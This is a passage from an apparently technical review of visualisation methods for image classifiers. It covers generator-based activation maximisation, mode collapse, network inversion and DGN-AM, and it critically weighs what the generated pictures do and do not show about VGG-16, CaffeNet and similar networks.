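For some classes, the pictures contained things that are not part of the object. The pictures for crib and cradle showed a baby, and the one for miniskirt showed bare legs. The harmonica and other musical instruments appeared with arms and fingers, and the tench with human fingers. The picture for muzzle included parts of a dog's face. Despraz and colleagues traced these additions to the training photographs, in which musicians hold the instruments and anglers hold up their catch. They suggested using generated pictures like these to find and remove biases in a training set.

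The explanation is plausible. Yang and colleagues found faces in 58.9% of the images in ImageNet's clothing classes and 47.6% of those in its musical instrument classes, compared with 1.7% for birds. Some of the pictures Despraz and colleagues made for channels in a late layer of VGG-16 resembled hands, so the network probably has channels that respond to hands and could contribute to a class score. In *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (2022), which used no generator, editing photographs to raise another classifier's tench score also sometimes made fingers or even faces appear.

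Despraz and colleagues thought the biases looked stronger in the pictures from the dog-trained decoder. VGG-16 was the same in both versions, so the difference must come from the generators and their settings. The dog-trained decoder might draw a hand more recognisably when VGG-16's gradients push the picture towards one, or it might add hands because people often hold dogs. The dog's face in the muzzle picture is the most doubtful case, since a decoder trained on dogs is especially good at drawing one. The baby is less doubtful, because babies are presumably rare in photographs of dogs.

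Despraz and colleagues chose the examples by eye and named half a dozen classes out of 1,000. They did not count how many pictures contained something extraneous, or how many lacked something that accompanies the class in the photographs. Since they published the full set, other researchers could make these counts by asking people who have not been told the class to list what they recognise in each picture.

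Judging by eye also depends on already knowing what the object looks like. Anyone can tell that a baby is not part of a cradle. Despraz and colleagues proposed applying the method to a classifier that sorts chest X-rays into "ill" and "healthy", hoping to discover unknown signs of lung cancer. But *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) cites a pneumonia detector that had learned to identify the hospital an X-ray came from. A researcher looking for unknown signs of disease could easily mistake a trace of the hospital's equipment for a sign of disease.

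### When the hand or the object is missing

The pictures suggest that a baby raises the score for a cradle and that hands raise the score for a tench. As with the dog in snow in the toy example, they do not show whether these features ever determine the network's answer. Despraz and colleagues did not remove the baby or the hands from a photograph and measure how the score changed. Other researchers' experiments indicate that the influence of such features on the answer varies a great deal between classes.

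Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, tested whether an ImageNet classifier relied on hands holding the fish to recognise tench, as an earlier visualisation tool had suggested. If so, it should have trouble with tench that nobody is holding. On new photographs from Google Images, it recognised 40 of 40 tench held by people, 39 of 40 in a net and 35 of 40 underwater. The small gap between held and underwater tench is uncertain, because if the two were equally easy, all five errors would still fall in the same group about 5% of the time. Underwater photographs also differ from the others in colour and sharpness, so the absence of hands may not explain the gap. Hands may raise this classifier's tench score, but it almost always recognised the fish without them.

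For miniskirts, the evidence points the other way. *Hard ImageNet* (Moayeri, Singla and Feizi, 2022) studied 15 classes, including miniskirt, for which the five internal features that contributed most to a ResNet50's class score were all spurious. A heatmap of the regions that mattered for one miniskirt photograph highlighted the legs. The researchers then covered the labelled objects in grey. A vision transformer still chose the original class for more than half of the images, even when the grey filled the whole rectangle around the object and hid its outline. This result combines all 15 classes, so it does not give a rate for miniskirts, but in many of these images the model could choose the original class from the surroundings alone.

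The pictures made for VGG-16 do not show this difference. The tench picture has a fish and fingers, the miniskirt picture has a skirt and legs, and both look like cases of the same bias. If VGG-16 behaves like the classifiers in these experiments, removing the fingers would rarely change the predicted class, while legs without a skirt might often be enough for it to predict "miniskirt".

It can be hard to remove only the suspected feature from an image, as with harmonicas. Yang and colleagues trained and tested 15 kinds of network, including VGG-16, on images with blurred faces. On average, the share of harmonica images with the right class among the top five guesses fell by 8.9 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for ImageNet as a whole. But faces overlap 29% of the area marked as harmonica, so the blur hides part of the instrument as well as the face, and it leaves the player's hands visible.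 Because the networks were trained on blurred images, the drop also doesn't measure how much a network trained on ordinary photographs relies on faces.

### A proper check for the cradle

A direct test would use VGG-16 and four groups of photographs: cradles with babies, empty cradles, babies without cradles, and rooms with neither. Someone who does not know how VGG-16 classifies the photographs should collect them, because choosing images by their scores would predetermine the result. Plumb and colleagues recommend a similar procedure, in which the researcher describes the suspected weakness in words and then gathers new images that match the description.

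The groups would still differ in other ways. For example, photographs of empty cradles might come mostly from shops, and those with babies mostly from homes. The second part of the test would therefore edit individual photographs, replacing the baby with plausible bedding and leaving the rest unchanged. A control edit of the same size elsewhere in the image would show how much of the change in the classifier's output comes from the editing itself. Adding a baby to photographs of empty cradles would show whether the effect also appears in photographs that originally had no baby.

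Both the logit and the answer matter, because the same drop in the logit can change the answer for one photograph but not for another. Suppose that removing the baby lowers the cradle logit from 14 to 11. VGG-16 still answers "cradle" if the runner-up is at 9, but not if it is at 12. The photographs of babies without cradles test whether the baby is enough on its own. Neuhaus and colleagues did this with other suspected features on a much larger scale.

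The generator needs its own control. Retraining the autoencoder on dog photographs without people and repeating the search for harmonica and tench would show whether the hands depend on what the decoder had learned to draw. Running the random generator several times from different starting weights would show whether the fingers appear consistently or only in a selected example. If fingers appeared in all of these pictures, there would be much stronger evidence that VGG-16's tench score responds to them. The edited photographs would still be necessary to test whether a high tench score ever depends on fingers being present.

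## One generator for all classes

Despraz and colleagues trained their network again for each class. A generator that takes the class as its input needs only one training run for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Karagounis built such generators for VGG-16 and CaffeNet, a classifier similar to AlexNet.

At each training step, the generator receives the index of a randomly drawn class c. Its loss is the cross-entropy, −log P(c), which is 2.3 if the fixed classifier gives c a probability of 10% and 0.01 if it gives c a probability of 99%.

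Training hardly converged when only the generator's first layer received the class number. Karagounis thinks some of the class information was lost through the network, and blames vanishing gradients, which shrink as they pass back through many layers. The remedy is a small block that turns the class number into a grid of values and combines it with the generator's own values at several depths.

The classes share most of the generator's weights, which makes the pictures harder to interpret. If the pictures for tench and harmonica contain the same texture, the classifier may respond to that texture for both classes, or the generator may repeat it only because of the shared weights. Training a separate generator for each of the two classes would help distinguish these explanations.

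The same scheme works for the channels of a hidden layer. Karagounis averages each channel's activations over all positions, applies a softmax across the channels, and uses the channel number in place of the class number. As with class probabilities, the softmax rewards images that activate one channel more than the others, which may not be the images that activate it most. For example, if two channels respond equally to fur and already outweigh all the others, drawing more fur barely raises either channel's softmax score.

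### The fooling rate as a measure of quality

Karagounis also added the pictures for all classes faintly to 1,000 photographs from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks. The generator's output lies between −1 and 1, so multiplying it by a coefficient of 10 changes each pixel value by at most 10 levels out of 255. VGG-16 changed its classification for about 30% of the combinations at coefficient 10 and for 94.5% at coefficient 35. For example, it changed its classification of one photograph from a bee to a tailed frog.

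Most comparisons of visualisations depend on people judging how natural the pictures look, so Karagounis proposes this fooling rate as a measure of quality. But a pattern can have a high fooling rate without depicting anything. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) computed a single pattern solely to change labels. With the same limit of 10 levels, the pattern changed VGG-16's label for 78.3% of ImageNet photographs. *Fast Feature Fool* (2017) reached 47.1% with a pattern made without any photographs. Both patterns would count as better visualisations by this measure, although neither method tries to depict a class. The figures are only roughly comparable, because the test images differed and Karagounis averaged over the pictures for every class.

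Some of the 30% may also be unrelated to what the pictures contain. Random noise of comparable strength changed about 10% of CaffeNet's answers in tests by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, and *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) reports 8–10% for random patterns. Karagounis does not report a control test with random noise.

Contrast also affects the fooling rate. Halving a picture's contrast would reduce its rate at coefficient 10 to what it was at coefficient 5, although a viewer would still recognise the same things in it. A texture that covers the whole image can also affect the score through more pixels than a single clear object on a plain background.

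The rate counts any change of label, even when the new label has nothing to do with the picture. A stricter version would count only photographs that take on the picture's class, and would subtract the rate for equally strong noise. A high score would be good evidence that the pattern drives the classifier towards that class, even on top of an unrelated photograph. It would not show that people can interpret the pattern, or that VGG-16 uses it to recognise real tailed frogs. Testing the last point would mean weakening the pattern in photographs of these frogs and checking whether the label changes.

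### Why generators collapse to one image

Karagounis's generator takes only the class number as input, so it produces one picture per class. Adding a random code to the input should allow many pictures per class, but the generator often learns to ignore the code, a failure known as mode collapse.

Cross-entropy does not stop the generator from drawing the same image of a class every time. Suppose the generator can draw two images of a class, and the classifier assigns that class a probability of 99% for the first and 90% for the second. Their losses are 0.01 and 0.11. Drawing each half the time gives an average loss of 0.06, so training favours drawing the first every time. Even if both images scored 99%, drawing both would not lower the average loss, because the loss for one image does not depend on the others.

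Tran, Le and colleagues (2023) measured the effect in *NAYER*, a paper on data-free distillation, which trains a "student" network to copy a larger one using only generated images. Their images imitated CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 pixel photographs in ten classes. A student trained on near-identical images did little better than guessing.

| Generator's input | Diversity score | Student's accuracy |
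|---|---|---|
| Class label | 0.013 | 12.35% |
| Random noise | 0.137 | 90.14% |
| Vector made from the class name | 0.016 | 13.52% |
| Class-name vector joined to noise | 0.013 | 13.29% |
| Class-name vector through a randomly reset layer | 0.139 | 93.48% |

The class label and the class-name vector contain no randomness, so the low diversity of the images generated from them is unsurprising. But joining noise to the class-name vector did not help. Tran and colleagues found that the generator's weights for the class-name vector had grown much larger than those for the noise. To fix this, they reset one layer to random values at each iteration, so that the randomness had to affect the output. Their loss had terms besides cross-entropy, so the experiment does not isolate cross-entropy as the cause.

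A generator that is free to choose the class can also neglect some classes. *Data-Free Learning of Student Networks* (2019) reports that the generated classes are unbalanced unless the loss includes an entropy term that rewards using all of them. Drawing the class at random, as Karagounis does, prevents this neglect but not the collapse within a class. *Diverse Image Priors for Black-box Data-free Knowledge Distillation* (2026) still uses an explicit diversity term. It trains a small network to tell each generated image from the others, and adjusts the images to make this easier.

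### Hiding the class from the generator

Suhail and Sethi (2025), in *Network Inversion of Convolutional Neural Nets*, try to prevent collapse partly by making the class label harder for the generator to infer. For a task with N classes, the generator receives the softmax of N random numbers, and the position of the largest value is the label. With three classes, (0.67, 0.24, 0.09) and (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) both stand for the first class. The generator has to learn this rule during training, which slows convergence and, they say, makes it explore more images.

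The generator enlarges this vector, together with a random code, into a grid of N × N positions. At this stage it also receives a matrix with ones in the class's row and column and zeros elsewhere. For the third of ten classes, the ones form a cross through the third row and column. Heavy dropout, which switches off random parts of the generator, adds more variation.

The cross gives each class a position in the image, which the class does not have in the classifier. If every picture of the third class had a stripe near the top, the stripe might come from the matrix. Retraining with the crosses assigned to different classes would show whether the stripe moves.

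Suhail, Tang and Sethi (2024), in *Network Inversion and Its Applications*, train the generator with a loss of four terms:

loss = α · KL + β · CE + γ · Cosine + δ · Ortho.

CE is the cross-entropy for the hidden label. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ P(k) log(P(k)/Q(k)), which compares the input vector P with the classifier's probabilities Q and is zero when they match. For the vector (0.67, 0.24, 0.09), KL is smallest when the classifier returns exactly that vector, while CE keeps falling until it returns (1, 0, 0). If β is ten times α, the combined loss is smallest at about (0.97, 0.02, 0.01), so training mostly pushes the generator towards images that the classifier labels confidently.

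The other two terms encourage diversity. Both use features from the classifier's last fully connected layers. Cosine is the cosine of the angle between the features of two images, averaged over all pairs in a batch. It is 1 if all the features point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Ortho is the average of (G_ij − δ_ij)², where G_ij is the inner product of the features of images i and j, and δ_ij is 1 when i = j and 0 otherwise.

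Ortho penalises repetition that Cosine can miss. Suppose four images form two identical pairs, and the features of one pair are exactly opposite to those of the other. The average cosine is −1/3, the lowest possible value for four images, although the batch contains only two distinct images. With features of length 1, Ortho is 0.75 for this batch and 0 for four images with perpendicular features. Both terms measure diversity only in the classifier's features, so a batch can score well and still look monotonous to a person.

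### Confident answers to unfamiliar images

The experiments used small convolutional classifiers for handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (FashionMNIST), house numbers (SVHN) and CIFAR-10. Suhail and colleagues trained the generators until the classifier gave the intended label to more than 95% of the generated images. They describe these images as confidently classified but unlike anything in the training data.

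The published grids do not show whether a single generator avoids collapse, because each column comes from a different generator. The researchers report that a heavier weight on Cosine made one generator's images more varied, but they give no measurement. In a plot of the classifier's features, the images of each class formed two clusters, and raising that weight produced more clusters. The number of clusters therefore depends on the loss and does not show how many distinct types the classifier recognises within a class.

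They also used sparse autoencoders, networks that break features down into a small number of active patterns. Training images and generated images of the same class activated different sets of patterns. The classifier can therefore reach the same label through different patterns, so the generated images may not be typical of the class.

*Network Inversion for Generating Confidently Classified Counterfeits* (Suhail and Sethi, 2025) replaced the soft vectors with vectors that have a 1 for the target class and 0 elsewhere. KL then equals −log Q(c), the cross-entropy, so the loss no longer limits the classifier's confidence. The classifiers gave the resulting images almost perfect confidence, although the images again looked unlike the training data. They are fooling images made by a generator instead of a pixel search. An untrained generator's bias towards smooth images is evidently not enough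 to guarantee a recognisable object, at least with these small classifiers and a loss that rewards unusual features.

A different loss produces recognisable images from the same kind of classifier. Suhail and Sethi (2024), in *Network Inversion for Training-Like Data Reconstruction*, require each image to keep its label when its pixels change slightly. They also penalise invalid pixel values, sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, and images for which the loss has a large gradient with respect to the classifier's weights. Training should already have made that gradient small for the training images. The generated images resembled the training data, but less closely as the training set grew from 1,000 images to 10,000 or, for digits and clothing, 60,000.

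One assumption is that a classifier is much more confident about training images than about arbitrary generated ones. The counterfeits undermine this assumption because the classifier is almost perfectly confident about them too. Much of the separation between a digit and a meaningless pattern must therefore come from the extra terms. Two of these, for valid pixels and smoothness, are priors that do not depend on the classifier.

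### Retraining the classifier on its own fooling images

*Network Inversion for Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses the strange images to improve the classifier by adding a "garbage" class for inputs that belong to no real class. In *TIE*, Suhail, Afroz and Sethi (2025) repeat this every epoch. They train the classifier, train the generator against it, and move generated images with uncertain labels into the garbage class. Over 20 epochs, the generated images change from noise into recognisable examples of digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 classes.

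The retrained classifiers are much better at rejecting unfamiliar inputs. One trained on MNIST put 89.5% of FashionMNIST images into the garbage class, compared with 23.4% for a classifier whose garbage class contained only the initial noise. The method also worked with CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, which have 100 and 200 classes, though accuracy on TinyImageNet's own classes was only 54.8%.

However, the clearer pictures describe only the retrained classifier. They cannot explain the original, which really did respond strongly to strange inputs. The selection also misses meaningless images that the classifier labels very confidently, because an image enters the garbage class only if its uncertainty exceeds the training average by half a standard deviation.

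### Recovering the training data from the weights

Yu and Wang, in *Generator Born from Classifier* (2023), also train a generator without photographs, but they do not ask for high scores. They rely on a theorem about gradient descent. Under certain conditions, prolonged training brings the weights, up to scale, to a point where they are as small as possible while the right class still leads every other class by a fixed margin on all training images. In its simplest form, the condition at that point is

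weights = Σ μ_i ∇[s(right class) − s(runner-up)],

where the gradient is with respect to the weights and μ_i is above zero only for the training images with the smallest margin. The weights thus contain information about the borderline training images.

For example, a classifier might label a point x in the plane positive when w · x is above zero. If its training data are the positive points (1, 1) and (1, −1) and the negative points (−1, −1) and (−1, 1), the smallest weights that give every point a margin of 1 are (1, 0), which is half of (1, 1) plus half of (1, −1). Activation maximisation would move a generated point right as far as its penalty allowed, perhaps to (10, 0), far from any training point. Yu and Wang's loss instead requires a weighted sum of the generated points to equal the classifier's weights, and each generated point to have the minimum margin. The two positive training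 points satisfy both conditions, but so does the single point (1, 0), so the training data cannot be fully recovered here. A neural network has many more weights, and each adds an equation that the generated images must satisfy.

In a test with 18 training points on a circle, the generated points gathered around the real ones instead of filling each class's whole region. The image experiments used fully connected classifiers trained on 500 MNIST digits, or on 100 faces of 32 × 32 pixels for tasks such as telling men from women. The generators drew digits and faces without processing a photograph, with some help from a smoothness penalty. These classifiers are much smaller than VGG-16, and the researchers trained them to convergence to meet the theorem's conditions. The pictures also show something different from a preferred input. They can reveal what accompanied a class in the training data,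 but not how much the classifier relies on it.

More recent work uses inversion for purposes that don't require recognisable images. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) inverts classifiers through a generator network to obtain test images for detecting backdoors, and its full method beat direct pixel optimisation at almost every setting. *Inverting Neural Networks* (2026) includes a method without a generator, which starts from the desired probabilities and calculates backwards through the layers. This method requires invertible activation functions and stops with an error when the calculation becomes unstable.

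Researchers who need realistic images often use generators already trained on photographs. According to *Confidently Wrong* (2026), modern attacks that try to reconstruct a classifier's private training images search the codes of a generator trained on public data, because maximising the class probability directly gives unrealistic images. *ProDG* (2026) uses a pretrained generative model to draw typical examples of what a frozen classifier responds to, and states that the method may work poorly for anything outside that model's training data.

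## Searching the inputs of a pretrained generator

A search can keep both the classifier and a generator pretrained on photographs fixed, and change only the generator's input code. Nguyen and colleagues called their 2016 version deep generator network activation maximisation (DGN-AM). Its pictures, which included whole table lamps and birds in natural colours, looked far more like photographs than earlier preferred inputs did. The realism also made it harder to tell what the classifier had contributed, and Nguyen and colleagues ran several experiments on that question.

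### A generator built around CaffeNet

The generator came from Dosovitskiy and Brox (2016), in *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks*. They trained it to reverse CaffeNet's computations up to fc6, the sixth of its eight layers, which describes the whole image with 4,096 numbers. For each ImageNet photograph x, they computed the code E(x), and the generator G had to rebuild the photograph from that code. The loss had three terms:

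loss = a‖G(E(x)) − x‖² + b‖C(G(E(x))) − C(x)‖² − c log D(G(E(x))).

The term weighted by a compares the two images pixel by pixel. The next term compares their features at CaffeNet's fifth layer, C. The last term uses D, a discriminator's estimate of the probability that the rebuilt image is a real photograph.

Comparing only pixels gave blurry images, for the same reason as in the dog-trained decoder. Leaving out the discriminator gave noisy images, because many unnatural images have almost the same features as a photograph. Without the feature term, the images were sharp but did not show the objects in the original photographs.

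Dosovitskiy and Brox measured how well different methods recovered an image from its fc6 code. In the table, 100% is the average distance between two unrelated test images.

| Method | Error in pixels | Error in fc6 features |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel search with a simple prior | 80% | 19% |
| Generator trained on pixels only | 46% | 79% |
| Generator trained on all three terms | 55% | 48% |

DGN-AM uses the kind of generator in the last row. Given the code of a photograph, this generator produces an image whose own code is almost half as far from the original code as an unrelated photograph's would be. The image looks like a photograph but matches the code only roughly, so a preferred input also includes whatever the generator changes.

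### The search and its settings

DGN-AM starts from a random code z and follows the gradient of

s(G(z)) − λ‖z‖, with λ = 0.005.

The penalty pulls the code gently towards zero. Nguyen and colleagues also clipped each number in the code to between 0 and three standard deviations, measured on the codes of ImageNet's validation photographs. Real fc6 codes contain no negative numbers because the layer replaces them with 0.

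Clipping improved the pictures substantially, but it limits each number separately, so the search can still reach combinations that no photograph would produce. When the researchers raised the scores for gazelle and brambling (a small finch) together, the resulting picture showed a brambling with a gazelle's horns.

The researchers tried random combinations of λ, the step size and the number of steps, and kept the settings that gave the best-looking pictures. They found no correlation between how strongly a picture activated a unit and how recognisable it was. Choosing settings by eye adds another prior, the researcher's idea of what a lamp or a finch should look like. This procedure would favour a setting that produced a clear lamp over one that produced a shapeless picture with a higher lamp score.

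Mishra, Stoller and colleagues (2019), in *GAN-based Generation and Automatic Selection of Explanations for Neural Networks*, replaced this judgement with a number. They studied a network that detects singing in music, and searched the codes of a generator trained on pop recordings. For each of 27 settings, they compared the activations of 50 generated examples with those of the 50 recordings that activated the unit most:

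D = (m₁ − m₂)² + v₁ + v₂ − 2√(v₁v₂),

where m₁ and m₂ are the two means and v₁ and v₂ the variances. The worst setting by this measure drove the activation as high as 78 with sounds unlike any real recording. The best one made only small changes to what the generator had produced from random codes. This is more consistent than judging by eye, but it still favours examples in which most of the content comes from the generator.

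The layer that the generator inverts also affects the pictures. Codes from CaffeNet's third or fifth layer usually gave repeated fragments, whereas fc6 codes gave much more coherent objects. This is probably because each number in an earlier layer's code describes only a small area, so the search has to arrange many areas independently. Nguyen and colleagues took the coherent pictures as evidence that CaffeNet captures the overall structure of objects as well as their colours and textures. But CaffeNet was the classifier in every comparison, so the difference between fragments and whole objects came from the generator and its code. The coherence of the fc6 pictures therefore cannot establish what CaffeNet has learned without further tests.

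### Adding a learned prior over codes

DGN-AM's pictures of any one class varied little. For the cardoon, a thistle-like plant, the search kept producing a close-up of a plant against a green background, even from different starting codes. The results resembled the nine photographs with the highest cardoon scores much more than a random selection of cardoon photographs. Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, set out to match the variety of the random selection. They changed the code h at each step to

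h + ε₁(R(h) − h) + ε₂ ∇ log P(c | G(h)) + noise.

R is a denoising autoencoder for codes. It moves an unusual code towards a more typical one, so R(h) − h points roughly towards likelier codes. The ε₂ term raises the probability of class c, and the noise encourages variety. DGN-AM is the special case where R(h) is always zero and there is no noise. Each step then shrinks the code slightly, which amounts to a Gaussian prior centred on zero.

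Using a separate autoencoder for R hardly improved the pictures. The version that worked best generates an image from the current code and passes it through AlexNet up to fc6, so that R(h) = E(G(h)). Its pictures were sharper and much more varied. For a unit in AlexNet's fifth layer that other researchers had called a face detector, they included human faces, dog faces and the windows of a house, whereas a single preferred input would have shown only one of these.

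The variety makes class pictures harder to interpret, though. The method aims to produce typical images of a class, so a picture can include things that usually appear with the object in photographs, even if the classifier ignores them. The prior also contained some of the classifier's own layers in the main experiments, because AlexNet was both the classifier under study and part of R.

### Separating the generator from the classifier

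*Feature Visualization* warned in 2017 that with a learned prior it may be unclear what came from the prior and what came from the network. Fel and colleagues stated the objection more strongly in 2023, writing that a generative prior introduces major biases and makes it "impossible to disentangle" the two contributions, although elsewhere in the same paper they call it difficult rather than impossible. The objection was one of their reasons for developing MACO. Görgün and colleagues repeated it in 2025.

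Nguyen and colleagues had already tested part of it in 2016. They trained three networks with CaffeNet's architecture, each on the 1,000 ordinary ImageNet classes plus an altered copy of each class. For one network, they cut each photograph in the altered classes into quarters and rejoined them in random order. For another, they changed the order of the colour channels from red, green, blue to blue, red, green, which turns an orange goldfish green. For the third, they blurred the photographs.

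They then ran DGN-AM with the same generator, which had learned to rebuild only unaltered photographs. The pictures for the ordinary classes often had coherent objects, natural colours and sharp details. Those for the altered classes showed cut-up objects, swapped colours or washed-out details, depending on the network.

This is good evidence that the classifier can override the generator. The generator was the same for both halves of each network, so a consistent difference between the brambling and its blurred copy must come from the classifier. The generator therefore does not simply draw an attractive photograph regardless of what the classifier responds to. But the researchers judged the pictures by eye, and the alterations affected the whole image and were easy to see.

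The design also put unusually strong pressure on each classifier to respond to the alterations. A network with separate classes for sharp and blurred bramblings can distinguish them only by their sharpness. An ordinary ImageNet classifier never has to make that distinction, so its brambling score may depend much less on sharp feathers, which the generator might add anyway. Training a network on blurred photographs alone would be a harder test, because the network would not be taught to score sharp images lower. If DGN-AM still drew sharp feathers for that network, they would have to come largely from the generator.

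The same reservation applies to a use that Nguyen and colleagues suggested in their 2019 survey. A programming error might swap the colour channels of every image before it reaches the network. Accuracy scores might not reveal the error, but strange colours in the preferred inputs could. This check should work for a goldfish, whose colour helps identify it, but less reliably for an object that comes in many colours.

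### Whole buses and patches of fur

Some DGN-AM pictures lacked a whole object. Dogs often appeared as patches of fur, and a school bus appeared off to one side of the image. In another experiment in the 2016 paper, Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the generator could not draw the standard view, which they called canonical, or whether the classifier did not favour it.

They chose five such classes and moved the canonical photographs of each into a new class, making 1,005 classes in all. A network trained on these classes produced different pictures for the two classes in each pair. The canonical class for school bus gave an entire bus with wheels and windows, and the one for Irish terrier gave a dog standing on its feet. The classes with the remaining photographs gave pictures much like the earlier ones. The generator could evidently draw whole buses and terriers, so a limit on what it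 could draw does not explain why the earlier pictures lacked them.

Nguyen and colleagues attributed the original pictures to the mixture of photographs in each class. Canonical photographs made up 2% of the school bus class, 3% of tabby cat, 4% of Irish terrier, 6% of hartebeest and 18% of cup. They made up 49% of brambling and 31% of table lamp, which DGN-AM usually drew whole, but only 19% of joystick, another class with canonical pictures. The gap between the two groups is therefore one percentage point.

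The small shares also weaken the experiment. ImageNet has about 1,300 training photographs per class, so the canonical school bus class started with about 26. The researchers brought it up to the usual size with data augmentation, which makes altered copies of existing photographs. The network may have learned the details of those few photographs instead of a general rule about whole buses. As with the blurred bramblings, the network also had to separate two classes that differed mainly in the property under test.

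A fixed generator can also show how a classifier changes during training. Nguyen and colleagues repeated the search at intervals while CaffeNet was being trained. The early pictures for swimming trunks showed people against a blue ocean, but by about 300,000 training steps the pictures had shifted towards the garment. The generator did not change, so it cannot account for the shift, though it might have added some of the ocean in the early pictures if it tends to draw blue water around people in swimwear.

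### Grass, faces and unfamiliar networks

The 2016 tests used blur and scrambled quarters, features to which the classifiers had to respond strongly, so they do not show how well the method works for subtler features. Grass that the generator usually draws with a lawn mower can appear even if the classifier does not respond to it, like the snow behind the dogs in the earlier example. If grass slightly lowered the score, the search would remove it only if some change to the code could do so without spoiling the mower. Features that the generator usually adds are therefore most likely to remain when the classifier responds to them weakly.

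One way to look for such habits is to repeat the search with another generator. Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, did this for units in artificial networks and neurons in the visual cortex of macaques. They compared the fc6 generator with BigGAN, which produces much more realistic images of objects. BigGAN was also less flexible, and when they tried to make it reproduce random photographs, it tended to generate objects whatever the target was.

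At one recording site in a macaque, the search with BigGAN ended with a picture of a bird-like animal on grass, and the search with the fc6 generator ended with a brown curved surface. The neurons responded about equally to both pictures, which shared a curved edge. In the BigGAN picture, that edge formed the bird's neck. Someone who saw only that picture might have concluded that these neurons respond to birds.

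Across the experiments on monkeys, two pictures for the same site were only slightly more similar than pictures for different sites, with average similarity scores of 0.414 and 0.397. The difference was statistically significant but small compared with the spread of the scores. The artificial units showed the same pattern. The fc6 generator also activated them more strongly than BigGAN did in every layer tested, including the layer that classifies objects, so the more realistic picture usually produced the weaker activation.

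A feature is more likely to come from the unit, rather than the generator, if it appears with both generators. But both learned from ImageNet, so they could both add grass if its photographs usually show mowers on grass. A generator trained on different photographs would be a better check. Xiao and Kreiman (2020), in *XDream*, found that a version trained on photographs of places activated CaffeNet's units about as well as the ImageNet version, though they compared only activations, not what the pictures contained.

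With the same fc6 generator, Nguyen and colleagues got worse pictures for GoogLeNet than for CaffeNet, and worse still for ResNet, whose architecture is less like CaffeNet's. They suggested that the generator may work well only for networks similar to the one it learned to invert, or that gradients may become less useful as they pass back through more layers.

In another experiment, CaffeNets trained on only 10% or 25% of ImageNet were less accurate and gave worse pictures than a fully trained one. This pattern doesn't extend to comparisons between architectures, because ResNet is much more accurate than CaffeNet but doesn't give better pictures.

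However, the generator can activate units in newer networks very strongly. Xiao and Kreiman searched its codes with a genetic algorithm, which needs no gradients. In nearly every layer tested across five ResNet and Inception networks, the resulting images typically produced higher activations than the best of 1.4 million ImageNet photographs. For CaffeNet's goldfish unit, the best photograph reached 40.55 and the generated image 72.42. The poorer pictures for ResNet therefore need not mean that the generator failed to activate ResNet's units. The lack of correlation in CaffeNet had already suggested that an image can activate a unit strongly without being recognisable.

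Finally, the generator draws some things badly. Nguyen and colleagues found that it drew the faces of people and other animals poorly, even for units that appeared to respond to them. The later version with a learned prior failed to produce good images of "people" or "giraffe" from captions. Nguyen and colleagues noted that neither is a category in the generator's training set, and they also suspected the captioning network, which was easy to fool. Missing categories cannot be the whole explanation, since the generator could draw ballrooms and jail cells for a network trained on scenes. If a preferred input for "harmonica" contains no face, the classifier may ignore faces, or the generator may be unable to draw one well enough.

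### Why the two elephants looked alike

The score that the search maximises can also cause a picture to omit what distinguishes a class. DGN-AM's pictures of Indian and African elephants were almost indistinguishable, and so were the photographs that most activated the units for the two classes, which suggests that the generator did not cause the similarity. Some other similar pairs differed visibly in both the photographs and the generated pictures. For instance, the bullfrog often had darker and rougher skin than the tree frog.

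Nguyen and colleagues had maximised the logit, so features common to both elephants counted in full, as with the hartebeest and the impala. The logarithm of the probability has a different gradient:

∇ log P(c) = ∇s(c) − Σ P(k) ∇s(k).

Suppose the classifier gives the African and Indian elephant classes a probability of 50% each. Making the trunk clearer raises both logits by 3, while enlarging the ears raises the African logit by 1 and lowers the Indian one by 1. A search that maximises the African logit gives the trunk three times as much weight as the ears. If the search maximises the log probability of the African class instead, the trunk contributes 3 − (1.5 + 1.5) = 0 and the ears contribute 1 − (0.5 − 0.5) = 1, so the search changes only the ears.

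Maximising the probability itself favours the same features, but its gradient is the one above multiplied by P(c). At the start of a search among 1,000 classes, P(c) may be around 0.001, which makes the gradient a thousand times smaller. Nguyen and colleagues suggest in their survey that this may explain the poor results of earlier searches on probabilities. According to *Feature Visualization*, a strong generative prior makes probabilities more practical to optimise.

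In preliminary tests in 2016, maximising the probability produced distinct patterns for the two elephants, but the researchers could not fully interpret them and did not publish the pictures. Even clear patterns would need careful reading, because a feature that both elephants share can be missing from the picture even though the classifier needs it to tell an elephant from a bus.

### From a disordered video to a test

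DGN-AM's most useful result about a decision rule came from LRCN, a video classifier trained to recognise 101 human activities. LRCN processes each frame with convolutional layers and passes the results in sequence to a recurrent network. Nguyen and colleagues generated a preferred video of 160 frames for each activity and found that the frames did not follow smoothly from one another. The video for basketball looked like a set of unrelated moments from a game.

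This suggested that LRCN ignores the order of the frames, but the generator could also explain the result. It produces still images and does not model motion, so smooth movement would appear only if the gradients from LRCN were strong enough to impose it. The researchers therefore shuffled the frames of real videos. The classification did not change substantially, and Nguyen and colleagues confirm in the survey that the most likely label was similar with and without shuffling.

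The shuffled videos test the rule directly, since they change only the order of the frames and involve no generator. The generated videos were still useful because they gave the researchers a reason to try this change. The result may partly reflect the dataset. A single frame of a basketball court is often enough to identify the activity, so LRCN could do well without learning much about motion.

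The survey describes a similar case with a captioning network. The researchers searched for images that would make it produce the caption "A bird is sitting on a branch", and got branches and trees without any birds. They then took a photograph of a bird on a branch that the network had captioned correctly and removed the bird with Photoshop. The new caption still mentioned a bird, so the branch was enough to produce the word, at least for that photograph.

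## Decoding the classifier's own layers

A decoder can also be used to reconstruct an ordinary photograph from the classifier's activations at a single layer. If a detail is reconstructed correctly, either the layer kept information about it or the decoder guessed it from the rest. Dosovitskiy and Brox's generator, which DGN-AM searches, is a decoder of this kind. The reconstructions show what a layer has kept, which can be very different from what raises a class score.

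### A reference for the decoder's own blur

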